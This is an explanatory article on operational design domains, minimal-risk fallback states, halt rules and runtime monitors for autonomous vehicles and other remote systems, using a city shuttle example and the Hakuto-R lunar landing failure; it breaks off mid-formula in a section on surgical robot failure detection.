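# Operational design domains and halt rules for autonomous systems that cannot reach a human quickly

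## What are an operational design domain and a fallback state?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an autonomous system's designers intend it to work. For a road vehicle, these conditions may be certain streets, a top speed, dry weather and daylight. A fallback state is the condition the system puts itself in when it cannot continue as planned. The terms come mainly from driverless cars, but spacecraft, ships, drones and underwater vehicles also need an ODD and a fallback state, and many of them work where no human can reach them quickly.

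Suppose a driverless shuttle runs on a fixed route through a city centre. Its domain covers those streets at low speed, in daylight and dry weather. One morning a road crew closes the shuttle's lane and sets out cones that lead traffic onto the other side of the road. Nobody has told the company that runs the shuttle, and the software has no plan for driving in the oncoming lane. The shuttle stops in front of the cones, switches on its hazard lights and sends a request to a control room, but the operator does not answer. Passengers are on board, cars are queueing behind, and the road crew is working a few metres ahead.

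An ODD exit is the moment when actual conditions stop matching the domain, whether or not the system notices. The shuttle's stop is its fallback state, which is called a minimal-risk condition (MRC) for road vehicles, and the movement that brought it there is a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM). Response time is the time from the shuttle's request to the moment a human answer takes effect. Holding time is how long the stop stays acceptably safe without outside help. If the response time exceeds the holding time, people are in danger even though every part of the shuttle worked as designed.

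### Where the definitions come from

SAE International, which sets standards for the car and aerospace industries, publishes the standard definitions in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. J3016 defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, traffic or the road itself. For example, a vehicle might be designed to work only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each feature has a single domain, which can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. A row of cones may therefore put the shuttle outside its domain even if the street, hour and weather are all within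 limits.

Some limits come from what a vehicle can perceive and others from how it can move. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives the examples of cameras that work poorly in bright, slanting sunlight and stopping distances that change on water or ice. According to SAE International, a manufacturer may also set limits for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management. Hawkins asks the developer to show that the vehicle drives safely within its limits, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state, if necessary by handing control to a human driver.

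The first version of J3016, issued in January 2014, used the phrase "driving mode" rather than "operational design domain". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the September revision, made "operational design domain" the preferred term for many of the same uses. By 2021 the committee advised against using "driving mode" to name the domain because it left out many of the relevant conditions.

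US regulators adopted the newer term at once. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (20 September 2016) announced a policy in which NHTSA, the national road-safety agency, asked manufacturers to document a domain for each automated system. A vehicle outside its domain should move to a minimal-risk condition, which might mean stopping, "preferably outside of an active lane of traffic (assuming availability)". British usage followed SAE's wording, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats.

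The meaning of the minimal-risk condition narrowed over the same years. NHTSA defined it as "a low-risk operating condition", and SAE in 2016 defined it as "a condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE's 2021 definition is "a stable, stopped condition", so the standard fallback state of a road vehicle is now a halt by definition.

### Who performs the fallback

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere a typical human could drive). From Level 3 upward, the automated driving system does all the driving while engaged, including steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to events. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback, which SAE International defines as the response to a system failure or an ODD exit. At Level 3 a human takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition, while at Level 4 the system reaches that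 condition itself.

A Level 3 system, such as one that drives in freeway traffic jams, relies on a "fallback-ready user", typically someone in the driver's seat. The user need not watch the road but must be ready to act on a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. Some Level 3 features can pull over on their own when there is a clear shoulder, but their designers do not promise that they can do so everywhere in the domain.

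A Level 4 system must perform the fallback itself, because its user is a passenger who may be asleep, and there may be nobody on board. A system that occasionally needs a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3 in SAE's scheme. The shuttle therefore counts as Level 4 only if it can reach its minimal-risk condition with nobody in the control room.

The strength of the promise depends on what counts as a minimal-risk condition, which SAE International leaves open. Depending on the failure, the domain and the surroundings, the vehicle may stop in its lane, move out of traffic before stopping, or even drive back to its depot. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published the objection that if the minimal-risk condition is whatever state the system can reach at the time, any system that reliably stops, anywhere, always achieves it. Every such system would then be Level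 4, leaving no Level 3.

The proposed fix splits the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best state the system can reach with whatever still works. The "expected" condition is the state that a fully working driving system should reach with this vehicle on this road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected, since no driver could do better. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, so that the system cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, a stop in the lane may still be the best it can attain. The expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, and the driving system has failed. By this test, the shuttle should have pulled out of the traffic lane if the street left room, because nothing was mechanically wrong with it. A weakness of the proposal, which its author concedes, is that the border between the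 driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

### Three reasons for needing a fallback

The most familiar reason is a fault, such as a broken radar, a crashed computing module or a failed main power supply. Designers can list such faults in advance and fit spares, like the backup power source that a vehicle uses to stop in one of SAE's examples.

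A foreseen exit from the domain involves no failure. It happens when, for example, the freeway ends, a traffic jam clears, or dusk falls on a vehicle allowed to drive only by day. The specification defines these limits, and the system can often use a map or clock to predict when it will reach them. It can prepare by prompting a passenger to take over or by choosing a good place to stop.

The remaining reason is a situation that nobody foresaw. SAE's definition of fallback doesn't cover this separately, and roadworks are an example that fits the definition awkwardly. In SAE's illustration of remote help, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced road construction *within* its domain and cannot get past. Under NHTSA's 2016 policy, a vehicle should handle road repair if its makers could reasonably have anticipated it. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain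 based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, doubt that a vehicle which cannot drive through a construction site is inside its domain, since a domain consists of the conditions the vehicle was built to handle.

This disagreement has practical consequences because an automated fallback begins only when the system detects a reason for it. The software can check a speed limit or a map boundary, but it has no check for an arrangement of cones that no designer thought of. J3016 also leaves some of the judgement to the system. If lane markings fade for a short stretch, a feature that needs them may continue by other means, and it determines when the gap has lasted too long. Hawkins points out that a condition missing from the written domain may also be missing from the safety tests, which leaves the developer with no evidence of how the vehicle will behave when that condition occurs.

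### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

An operator who did answer the shuttle could provide remote assistance or drive it remotely. In remote assistance, the operator gives advice or confirmation to a vehicle that still drives itself. The operator might see through the cameras that the object in the lane is an empty bag and tell the vehicle to proceed, or might draw a new path around the roadworks. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes in real time. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

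The difference between remote assistance and remote driving matters most when the radio link fails, because an assisted vehicle loses only its adviser while a remotely driven one loses its driver. Brettin and colleagues describe a case very like the shuttle's. An automated vehicle reaches a construction site and calls an operator, who starts to guide it through, but halfway through the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the automated system cannot perform a proper minimal-risk manoeuvre because it is outside its domain. They call this an undefined state, in which the vehicle might hit the construction workers or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

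Remote assistance does not remove the difficulty, because a vehicle halfway along a path drawn by an operator may also be somewhere its own software cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues would therefore allow teleoperation only where the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal-risk condition without the operator, using a system dedicated to that manoeuvre. In their view, the safety argument should not depend on the network's reliability, because the vehicle's manufacturer controls neither the network's masts nor the traffic on them.

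### Why a minimal-risk condition may not be safe

A minimal-risk condition is a stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, but despite its name, it is not necessarily safe. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". That definition sets a threshold for acceptable risk, whereas a minimal-risk condition only has to be less risky than continuing. A car that stops in a fast lane because its sensors have failed may be far less dangerous than one that keeps driving without them, yet still pose an unreasonable risk.

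International standards disagree on whether a minimal-risk condition is the same as a safe one. According to Stolte and colleagues, the draft of ISO 21448 equated the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart. Stolte and colleagues favour the separation and conclude that a minimal-risk condition "is not necessarily safe". Brettin and colleagues adopt this distinction and add that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called minimal-risk, even if it happens to end well.

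When a Level 3 user ignores a request to intervene, or when damage disables the driving system, the vehicle may brake to a stop in its path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as reaching a minimal-risk condition. A car stopped in its lane can therefore fall under either term, depending on which part of the vehicle stopped it, even though the danger to a driver coming up behind is the same.

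The taxonomy also precisely defines two terms that engineers often use loosely. Broadly, a fail-safe system ends its task and moves to a safe state after a fault, and a fail-operational system continues the task. Stolte and colleagues assign the system a value *o(f)* for a given combination of faults *f*. This value is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped performing it, and −1 otherwise. If the function continues, they compare the system's available performance with its nominal performance, which is the performance expected without faults.

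| Label | *o(f)* | Function after the fault | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | Continues | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Continues | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | Stops, in a safe state | None |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | No safe state | Not considered |

Their example is an electronic steering system with two motors. If one motor develops a fault and switches itself to a state in which it applies no force, that motor is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the force the steering needs, the steering system as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only part of that force, but enough to steer safely, the system is fail-degraded. Halting safely can depend on systems that keep working after a fault. For example, a shuttle that has to pull over needs working steering and brakes until it has done so.

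Each label holds only for the faults the designers considered, and one combination of faults they missed is enough to invalidate the label for the whole system. The labels also assume that the designers specified the system sufficiently. The table does not cover a shuttle that is working correctly but meets cones it cannot interpret, because no fault has occurred.

### What a halt rule assumes

A halt rule requires a system to stop and wait for a human when it cannot continue. This works only if the system can stop safely where it is and help arrives before staying there becomes dangerous.

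Help can be late because signals take time to travel, because the link is broken, or because the human is busy, perhaps with another vehicle that asked for help a moment earlier. Signal delay matters a great deal between planets, though hardly at all across a city.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine as well as the place. A drone falls if it shuts off its motors in mid-air, so a remotely supervised drone follows a preset lost-link procedure when its radio link fails. A spacecraft cannot stop, so its fallback state, called safe mode, maintains power, temperature and a radio link while the spacecraft waits for commands.

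The two assumptions can fail separately. A shuttle stopped at a quiet kerb can wait an hour for an operator with little consequence beyond delaying its passengers, but one stopped across a railway line may be in danger before even an attentive operator understands what is on the screen.

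## How is a system limited to conditions approved in advance?

A halt rule needs a boundary between the conditions in which a system may work and those in which it must stop. Developers set this boundary by listing measurable conditions, such as rainfall or road type, and stating which values of each they permit. Engineers use the list to choose tests, authorities use it to decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road, and the vehicle's software compares it with conditions on the road ahead.

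### What goes into a written domain

*Road Vehicles* (2023), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503, provides the common structure for road vehicles. It sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is anything with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A movable bridge counts because it stays in the same place when it opens. Environmental conditions include weather, light and the quality of the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

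Each class branches into attributes and subattributes, and a developer who approves an attribute approves everything beneath it. Approving rain without a limit therefore includes heavy rain. If the system can handle only light rain, the developer has to specify that limit, which is 2.5 millimetres an hour in ISO's example.

Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can include a duration, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal by the University of Warwick's WMG for the UN text on safety cases, adds that dependencies exist between values as well as between attributes.

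Brettin and colleagues describe two other taxonomies. One, by Mendiboure and colleagues, adds digital infrastructure and the vehicle's own capabilities. The other, for ships, is called an operational envelope and includes what the human operators can do.

### The design, the place and the present moment

ISO distinguishes the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain is the set of conditions expected where the owner wants to use the vehicle. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle now. The vehicle is inside its ODD as long as the ODD includes the current combination of conditions. Combinations that are in the target domain but outside the ODD can occur on the vehicle's route even though the vehicle wasn't designed for them, so these are the combinations that require a fallback.

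ISO expects some of these combinations to remain in every practical case, because no written domain covers everything that can happen on a real road. It also describes the target domain as a requirement that every vehicle's ODD should meet. Both can be true if the target domain is a document written by a city, since that document will be incomplete too. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) attributes many misunderstandings in this area to ambiguous definitions and proposes a mathematical model to replace them.

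ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive development tools, gives an example of such a comparison. The expected conditions in a city are traffic at up to 60 km/h, high traffic density, every kind of road user except lorries, and all weather, including fog and snow. A vehicle's ODD allows speeds up to 50 km/h, low or medium traffic density, no cyclists, and only sun or rain. The difference in speed may not be a problem, because a vehicle that cannot drive at 60 km/h may still cope with others that do. But the vehicle cannot handle the city's dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow, so ASAM concludes that it may not drive itself there.

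Some regulators already ask for a target domain. According to Brettin and colleagues, Germany's new regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires one covering geography, network coverage, weather, time and traffic.

### A domain for the shuttle

Suppose the company running the city-centre shuttle decides to allow light rain as well as dry weather. A short version of the shuttle's domain might look like this.

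| Class | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Inside a geofence around the route |
| Scenery | Road type | Local streets with a limit of 30 km/h or less |
| Scenery | Road surface | Paved, without ice or snow |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | Less than 2.5 mm an hour |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight, at least 1,000 lux |
| Environmental conditions | Connectivity | Working data link to the control room |
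| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Dynamic elements | Shuttle's speed | Up to 25 km/h when dry, up to 15 km/h in rain |

One morning, with rain falling at 1 millimetre an hour, the shuttle follows a cyclist along its route at 12 km/h. It meets the conditions in every row of the table, so it is inside its domain. At 20 km/h it would be outside, because the permitted speed depends on the rain and 20 km/h is too fast for this much, but it could return by slowing down.

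At noon the drizzle becomes a downpour of 6 millimetres an hour. The conditions in the other seven rows still hold, but the shuttle is now outside its domain and has to begin its fallback.

Suppose that on a dry afternoon a crane damages an overhead cable and leaves it hanging across the street at windscreen height. The street is inside the geofence, the light is good, the data link works and the shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h. The conditions in all eight rows are met, so a program that checks them reports that the shuttle is inside its domain, although nobody designed or tested the shuttle for a hanging cable.

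The cones that stopped the shuttle earlier would pass the same check. The company can add rows to exclude more conditions, but only those that someone has already thought of. It could exclude roadworks with a ninth row, since ISO lists temporary road structures among its scenery attributes, and cables with a tenth after the first incident.

One way to handle conditions the list leaves out is to set a default. A restrictive domain excludes anything not listed, while a permissive one allows it. ASAM recommends considering the restrictive mode for the domain as a whole. It quotes MUSICC, a scenario-catalogue project, which pointed out that the real world may contain conditions the taxonomy has no term for. A restrictive definition clearly places these outside the domain, but a permissive one leaves their status unclear.

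Under the restrictive rule, an investigator could establish afterwards that the hanging cable was outside the shuttle's domain. The shuttle can't apply the rule at the time, because its software has no variable for cables. Even if it detected the cable, the list would not specify what to do next. Braking hard may be right if the cable is 30 metres ahead and wrong if it is already caught on the roof.

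### Domains that software can read

People can disagree about what terms like "heavy rain" mean in a written domain. Irvine and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreement with a structured form of natural language, whose statements include a condition, exclude it or attach a further condition to it. Rabe writes in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* that they intended it for regulators and system engineers. The same group then produced a formal version in *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (Schwalb, Irvine and colleagues, 2021), with a precise logic, so that a specification determines for every situation whether it is in the domain.

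ASAM's concept paper describes OpenODD, a shared format for describing operational design domains. A statement such as "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain" works like a database query that selects some situations and rejects the rest. The writer must first define each vague term by measurements, so that the statement is either true or false for every situation. In one of ASAM's examples, rain is heavy when more than 5 millimetres fall an hour and the drops are more than 1 millimetre across.

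ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025. Developers can write a domain as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text data format, and convert between the two. OpenODD also covers target and current domains, which makes comparisons like the one between the city and the vehicle easier to automate. *VeriODD* (2025) presents a tool that translates YAML descriptions into SMT-LIB, an input language for automated logic solvers.

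These formats clarify the listed conditions but do not add missing ones. ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive and asks only that a domain be complete relative to its taxonomy, with a decision for every attribute. The shuttle's table could meet that standard and still omit the cable.

### Keeping the vehicle inside the line

A geofence, a boundary on a digital map, is one of the simplest ways to enforce a domain. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* gives the example of an automated parking feature whose domain is a geofenced campus. A geofence also shortens the specification, because the streets inside it already determine many of the road types, junctions and speed limits. However, ISO treats everything inside an approved zone as part of the domain unless the developer explicitly excludes it, so a level crossing that the developer forgets to exclude counts as approved.

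An activation check prevents the system from switching on when conditions do not match its domain. ISO wants developers to test that the system rejects such attempts. The check covers only the start of a trip, and rain may begin ten minutes later. The vehicle therefore has to keep comparing current conditions with its domain and forecast an approaching boundary early enough to act. ISO allows it to hand over control, perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, or continue in a degraded mode with lower performance. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may monitor conditions instead.

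Speed limits differ from most other limits because the vehicle controls its own speed. When rain begins, the shuttle can stay inside its domain by slowing to 15 km/h, but it must first detect the rain. ISO 34503 covers how to write a rainfall limit such as "2.5 mm an hour", but it excludes requirements for monitoring, so it does not specify how accurately a vehicle must measure rainfall.

### Domains that shrink and domains in pieces

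With a single fixed boundary, a small loss of capability can force the same halt as a large one. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a restricted operational domain, a part of the ODD in which the vehicle can still drive safely with whatever is working. If a sensor fails and the vehicle can no longer see as far, for example, it loses only the parts of its domain that need long sight. The shuttle might continue at 10 km/h instead of stopping in the street.

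*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020), a survey of such designs, describes how health monitors report the state of each subsystem to a manager program, which works out the current restrictions. A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is within them, and a supervisor selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Colwell's thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reports a working proof of concept. The survey's main reservation is that the design leaves for future work how the driving software should use the monitoring results. A planner that isn't given a restriction may keep choosing manoeuvres that the supervisor has to interrupt.

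Mut, Sauter and colleagues, in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, similarly propose that a vehicle with weakened brakes lower its top speed or leave larger gaps, and perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre only if it can find no safe combination of limits. They argue that adjusting the limits is safer than stopping somewhere unknown or dangerous. Their short paper does not test the idea. The vehicle would also have to work out its new limits in real time while its brakes were failing.

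Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, divide the domain for a different reason. They start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye that includes a formula for the minimum safe gap *d* to the car in front:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the vehicle behind and *u* that of the one in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, while the one behind accelerates at *a* during its reaction delay *ρ* and then brakes only at its guaranteed minimum, *b*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

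The required gap between vehicles depends heavily on how hard the rear one can brake. Koopman and colleagues calculate gaps for two vehicles travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), with a delay of half a second. If the rear vehicle can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration due to gravity) and the front one at no more than 1 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the rear vehicle is on ice and can count on only 0.05 g, the gap grows to 695.3 metres. A single domain that included ice and always assumed the worst would therefore require almost 700 metres between cars even on a dry road.

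Their solution is to split the ODD into micro-domains, each with narrow limits on braking, weather or other conditions, and to prove a safe gap for each. The vehicle switches between them as conditions change. It can also switch before a hazard is confirmed, for instance by assuming ice on a bridge in near-freezing weather or slowing sharply when a ball rolls into the street, since a child may follow.

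The proof for each micro-domain holds only if the vehicle has chosen the right micro-domain. A car that mistakes ice for dry asphalt will keep a 40-metre gap that is too short for ice. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and argue that it is easier to manage once it is separate from the proofs, but they leave the full mathematics of switching between micro-domains to future work. They also designate "defensive" regions outside the ODD, where a vehicle forced out of the ODD tries to remain safe, usually by stopping.

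### Linking a domain to evidence, and enlarging it

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The domain defines that use. ISO requires developers to derive test scenarios from the domain, adding the behaviour of other road users to the listed conditions. Tests should cover how the system behaves inside the domain, at its boundary and outside it. For the shuttle, testers would drive it in rain just below 2.5 millimetres an hour, confirm that it begins its fallback just above that rate, and check that it cannot be started at night.

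If software learns from examples, its domain must also be linked to its training data. Rabe proposes to describe an ODD as a set of scenarios and to match each recorded data point to the scenarios it illustrates. If the shuttle's domain includes cyclists in light rain but no recording shows one, the matching would reveal the gap before the shuttle drives. This is a dissertation plan, and Rabe has not yet tested it on the standard driving datasets.

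A developer who enlarges a domain must also extend the evidence, and the work can grow quickly. If each of the shuttle's eight attributes had three permitted values that could combine freely, there would be 6,561 combinations. A fourth value for light, to allow driving at dusk, would add 2,187 more, because dusk can occur with every combination of the other seven attributes. Many of these would need no new test, since dusk does not affect the brakes, but someone would have to justify each omission. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes a method for this, which compares the old and new domains and links their elements to safety requirements.

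Adding a new region involves similar steps, according to a procedure for remotely driven vehicles by Hans and colleagues, which Brettin and colleagues describe. A company examines the region's features, such as its speed limits, and uses a model to predict how often the connection will fail, because measuring the failure rate directly would take too much data. It then validates the connection, the system and the remote operators before adding the region. If monitoring later detects a change, the vehicle goes into a minimal-risk state until the company has evaluated the change.

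Koopman and colleagues suggest expanding what a vehicle may do rather than where it may go. A new vehicle could operate in a wide range of conditions below 20 km/h, where it can stop quickly and is less likely to kill a pedestrian. Its developers would then validate micro-domains for faster driving one by one, starting with the most common situations. This could put vehicles on the road sooner than waiting until developers had considered every scenario. However, low speed offers much less protection against a hazard like the hanging cable, or on a road where faster traffic approaches from behind.

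### Can developers draw the domain to suit the product?

ISO lets the manufacturer set the domain's boundary, and AVSC (2020), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, also describes the manufacturer as defining the domain. A developer could therefore exclude every condition in which the system performs badly and truthfully call the system safe within its domain. After a crash, the developer could point out that the vehicle had been outside that domain.

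An operational design domain (ODD) is supposed to exclude conditions the system cannot handle. A company that has no evidence that its shuttle can drive safely in snow is right to keep it off the road when it snows. But if the target domain contains conditions that the ODD leaves out, ISO calls for measures to reduce the resulting risk. A company that excludes rain in a rainy city therefore has to show that its shuttle can fall back safely whenever it rains. The service would also stop so often that few cities would buy it.

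Outsiders can also set requirements. A city council can write the operational design domain (ODD) it needs into a contract, and ISO recommends that developers compare their own ODD with such requirements before deployment. A regulatory text quoted by DGITM (2022), part of the French transport ministry, requires that the system be designed to be "free from unreasonable risks" within its declared boundaries, so a narrow domain does not excuse poor performance.

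A limit on operating conditions is much less useful when the vehicle cannot detect it. ISO requires developers to define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still within them, and Koopman and colleagues consider separate micro-domains useful only if the vehicle can observe or reliably estimate the difference between them. A limit such as "no unusual road layouts" fails this test. The developer could use it as an excuse after almost any accident, but it would never make the vehicle stop, because no sensor measures how unusual a layout is.

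## How does a system know it has met something it was not designed for?

A halt rule takes effect only after something on board raises an alarm, usually a runtime monitor. This program runs beside the driving or flying software and keeps checking whether the system can still rely on it. Rain above the shuttle's limit is easy to detect because a sensor can measure it. The hanging cable is much harder to detect because a monitor would have to use indirect signs, such as a camera image unlike any in the training data, or a laser scanner that detects an obstacle where the camera software classifies the road as open.

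A monitor can fail by missing a real ODD exit or by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. Designers can usually make one of these errors less frequent by moving the alarm threshold, but this makes the other more frequent.

### What the designers knew in advance

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle is safe in them. For the shuttle, the four areas might contain these examples.

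| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Following a cyclist in light rain | Driving on ice |
| **Unknown** | Passing a building wrapped in bright fabric | Meeting a cable at windscreen height |

Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas. They can deal with ice by improving the shuttle or by excluding ice from its domain. They have to find unknown dangers, through test drives and simulation, before they can work on them as known ones. Some unknown dangers will remain when the vehicle goes into service, and the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

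Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, approach the same problem from the vehicle's side. They list nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might start a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Some arise within the domain, such as a hardware fault, a lost radio connection, flash ice or roadworks with special signals. Others concern the domain's limits, as when a driver fails to take over before the domain ends. To these two familiar groups they add a third, reasons that are "unconsidered by design":

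- temporary requirements imposed from outside
- hazards that designers could have foreseen but did not consider
- hazards they did consider, at values beyond those they assumed
- situations or combinations that nobody imagined, or that designers dismissed as too improbable
- major changes in conditions that no update took into account
- incorrect behaviour by the occupants

The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. Kröger and Brettin place local heavy rain among the problems within the domain, whereas a downpour takes the shuttle outside its domain. The third group is still useful because it shows where ready-made checks run out. Among the unconsidered reasons, only a hazard that exceeds its assumed value provides an obvious number to check, and only if the vehicle measures it.

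### Comparing conditions with the list

A domain monitor compares current conditions with the written limits. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks the safety argument for such a monitor into separate claims. The vehicle must correctly classify the present value of each condition, compare it with the permitted values, and recognise when it has left the domain. That recognition must then trigger a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

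A measurement error makes every later step unreliable, even when the comparison itself works correctly. For example, if a dirty sensor reports only 2 millimetres of rain an hour during the noon downpour, which is below the shuttle's limit, the system will classify the shuttle as inside its domain.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents a domain monitor for software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The domain requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must also be inside a cone-shaped approach zone, which means it is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and tilted by no more than 10 degrees. To check whether the aircraft is in the zone, the monitor uses position and attitude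 data, which satellite navigation and inertial sensors could supply in flight.

Rules like these are simple enough for engineers to verify and certify. But this monitor does not check the weather, because the image collection contains no weather data. To test other kinds of monitor, the researchers added fog, blur and noise to the images without changing the recorded position and attitude. The domain monitor could not detect any of these changes, even though the written domain excludes fog.

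A domain monitor therefore misses limits that no sensor measures, as well as conditions that nobody listed. Some research assumes that a working domain-exit monitor exists. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for instance, makes this assumption when it tests its own perception-error monitor.

### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks learn from examples and tend to perform worse on inputs unlike those examples, often while assigning high confidence to their outputs. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such inputs. It requires only a description of the training data, so designers do not have to list the possible dangers.

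Dario and colleagues built a deliberately simple version for the runway finder. They calculated four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edge detail. They then fitted a statistical distribution to each property and marked its most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. In flight, the monitor calculates the same four properties for each new image and rejects it if any falls in an extreme range.

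This method can detect thick fog, which washes out edges and colour, but it is likely to miss a cable across a street, which barely changes any of the four properties. Detecting a new kind of object, rather than a change in how familiar things look, takes a more complex method that can interpret what the image contains. The simple method will also wrongly reject between 1% and 4% of ordinary images if each of its four ranges excludes 1% of them.

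Unfamiliar inputs are also not the same as inputs outside the domain. When Dario and colleagues checked their 12,212 training images against the approach zone, only 7,868, or about 64%, were inside it, so they removed the rest. If they had kept those images, the monitor would have learned to treat some views from outside the domain as familiar.

A network may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so unfamiliarity does not by itself show that an input is unsafe. In the terms of ISO 21448, a detector of unfamiliar inputs reacts to unknown scenarios whether they are hazardous, like the cable, or not, like the wrapped building. A halt rule triggered by the detector would stop the shuttle for both.

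For this reason Dario and colleagues separate out-of-distribution detection from monitors that look for signs of an error inside the network or in its output. They record the network's internal values whenever it correctly locates a runway in the training data, and enclose those values in a set of numerical boxes. If a later detection produces values outside every box, the monitor rejects it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the failure that such a monitor should catch, in which an image can look valid and lead to a confident answer even though the internal features that the answer normally depends on are absent. But a monitor that examines each detection can't help when the network detects nothing, which is probably what would happen with the cable.

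### When two sources disagree

Another approach compares two estimates of the same quantity. They may come from different sensors, from a sensor and a prediction, or from separately trained models. A large disagreement shows that at least one estimate is wrong, so the monitor can detect an error without identifying its cause. The method fails when both sources make the same mistake, as two cameras may in fog. It also does not show which source to trust.

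The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, and the outcome depended on whether the lander could recognise a situation it was not designed for. The lander calculated its altitude with an inertial unit, which senses acceleration, and measured it with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reported that the two altitudes agreed during the first part of the descent. The lander then passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and the measured altitude rose sharply.

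The reading was valid. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the software had a filter to protect against a faulty sensor, which rejected any measurement too far from the lander's estimate. The filter classed the jump as a fault, and the software ignored the rangefinder from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre a second, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. At that speed the remaining descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The fuel ran out first, and ispace believes the lander then fell to the surface.

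The comparison correctly detected a disagreement, but a rule chosen before launch wrongly attributed it to a faulty sensor. The rule would have been sensible over flat ground, where a sudden jump of kilometres would almost certainly mean a broken instrument. But ispace had changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the route. A filter that accepted the rangefinder again after a run of consistent readings might have saved the lander. That filter would be dangerous if the instrument were stuck on a wrong value, so the designers would have needed further evidence, such as a terrain map, to tell the two cases apart.

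### How monitors perform in tests

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent figures. The robot had learned four surgical tasks by imitating a human operator, two in simulation and two on real equipment. A monitor learned from successful demonstrations how the camera view should change after each command, then scored every short stretch of video by how far it departed from the predicted change.

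To set the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded *N* successful runs, took the highest score from each and sorted these peaks from lowest to highest. If *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm during a successful run, the threshold is the peak at position

⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

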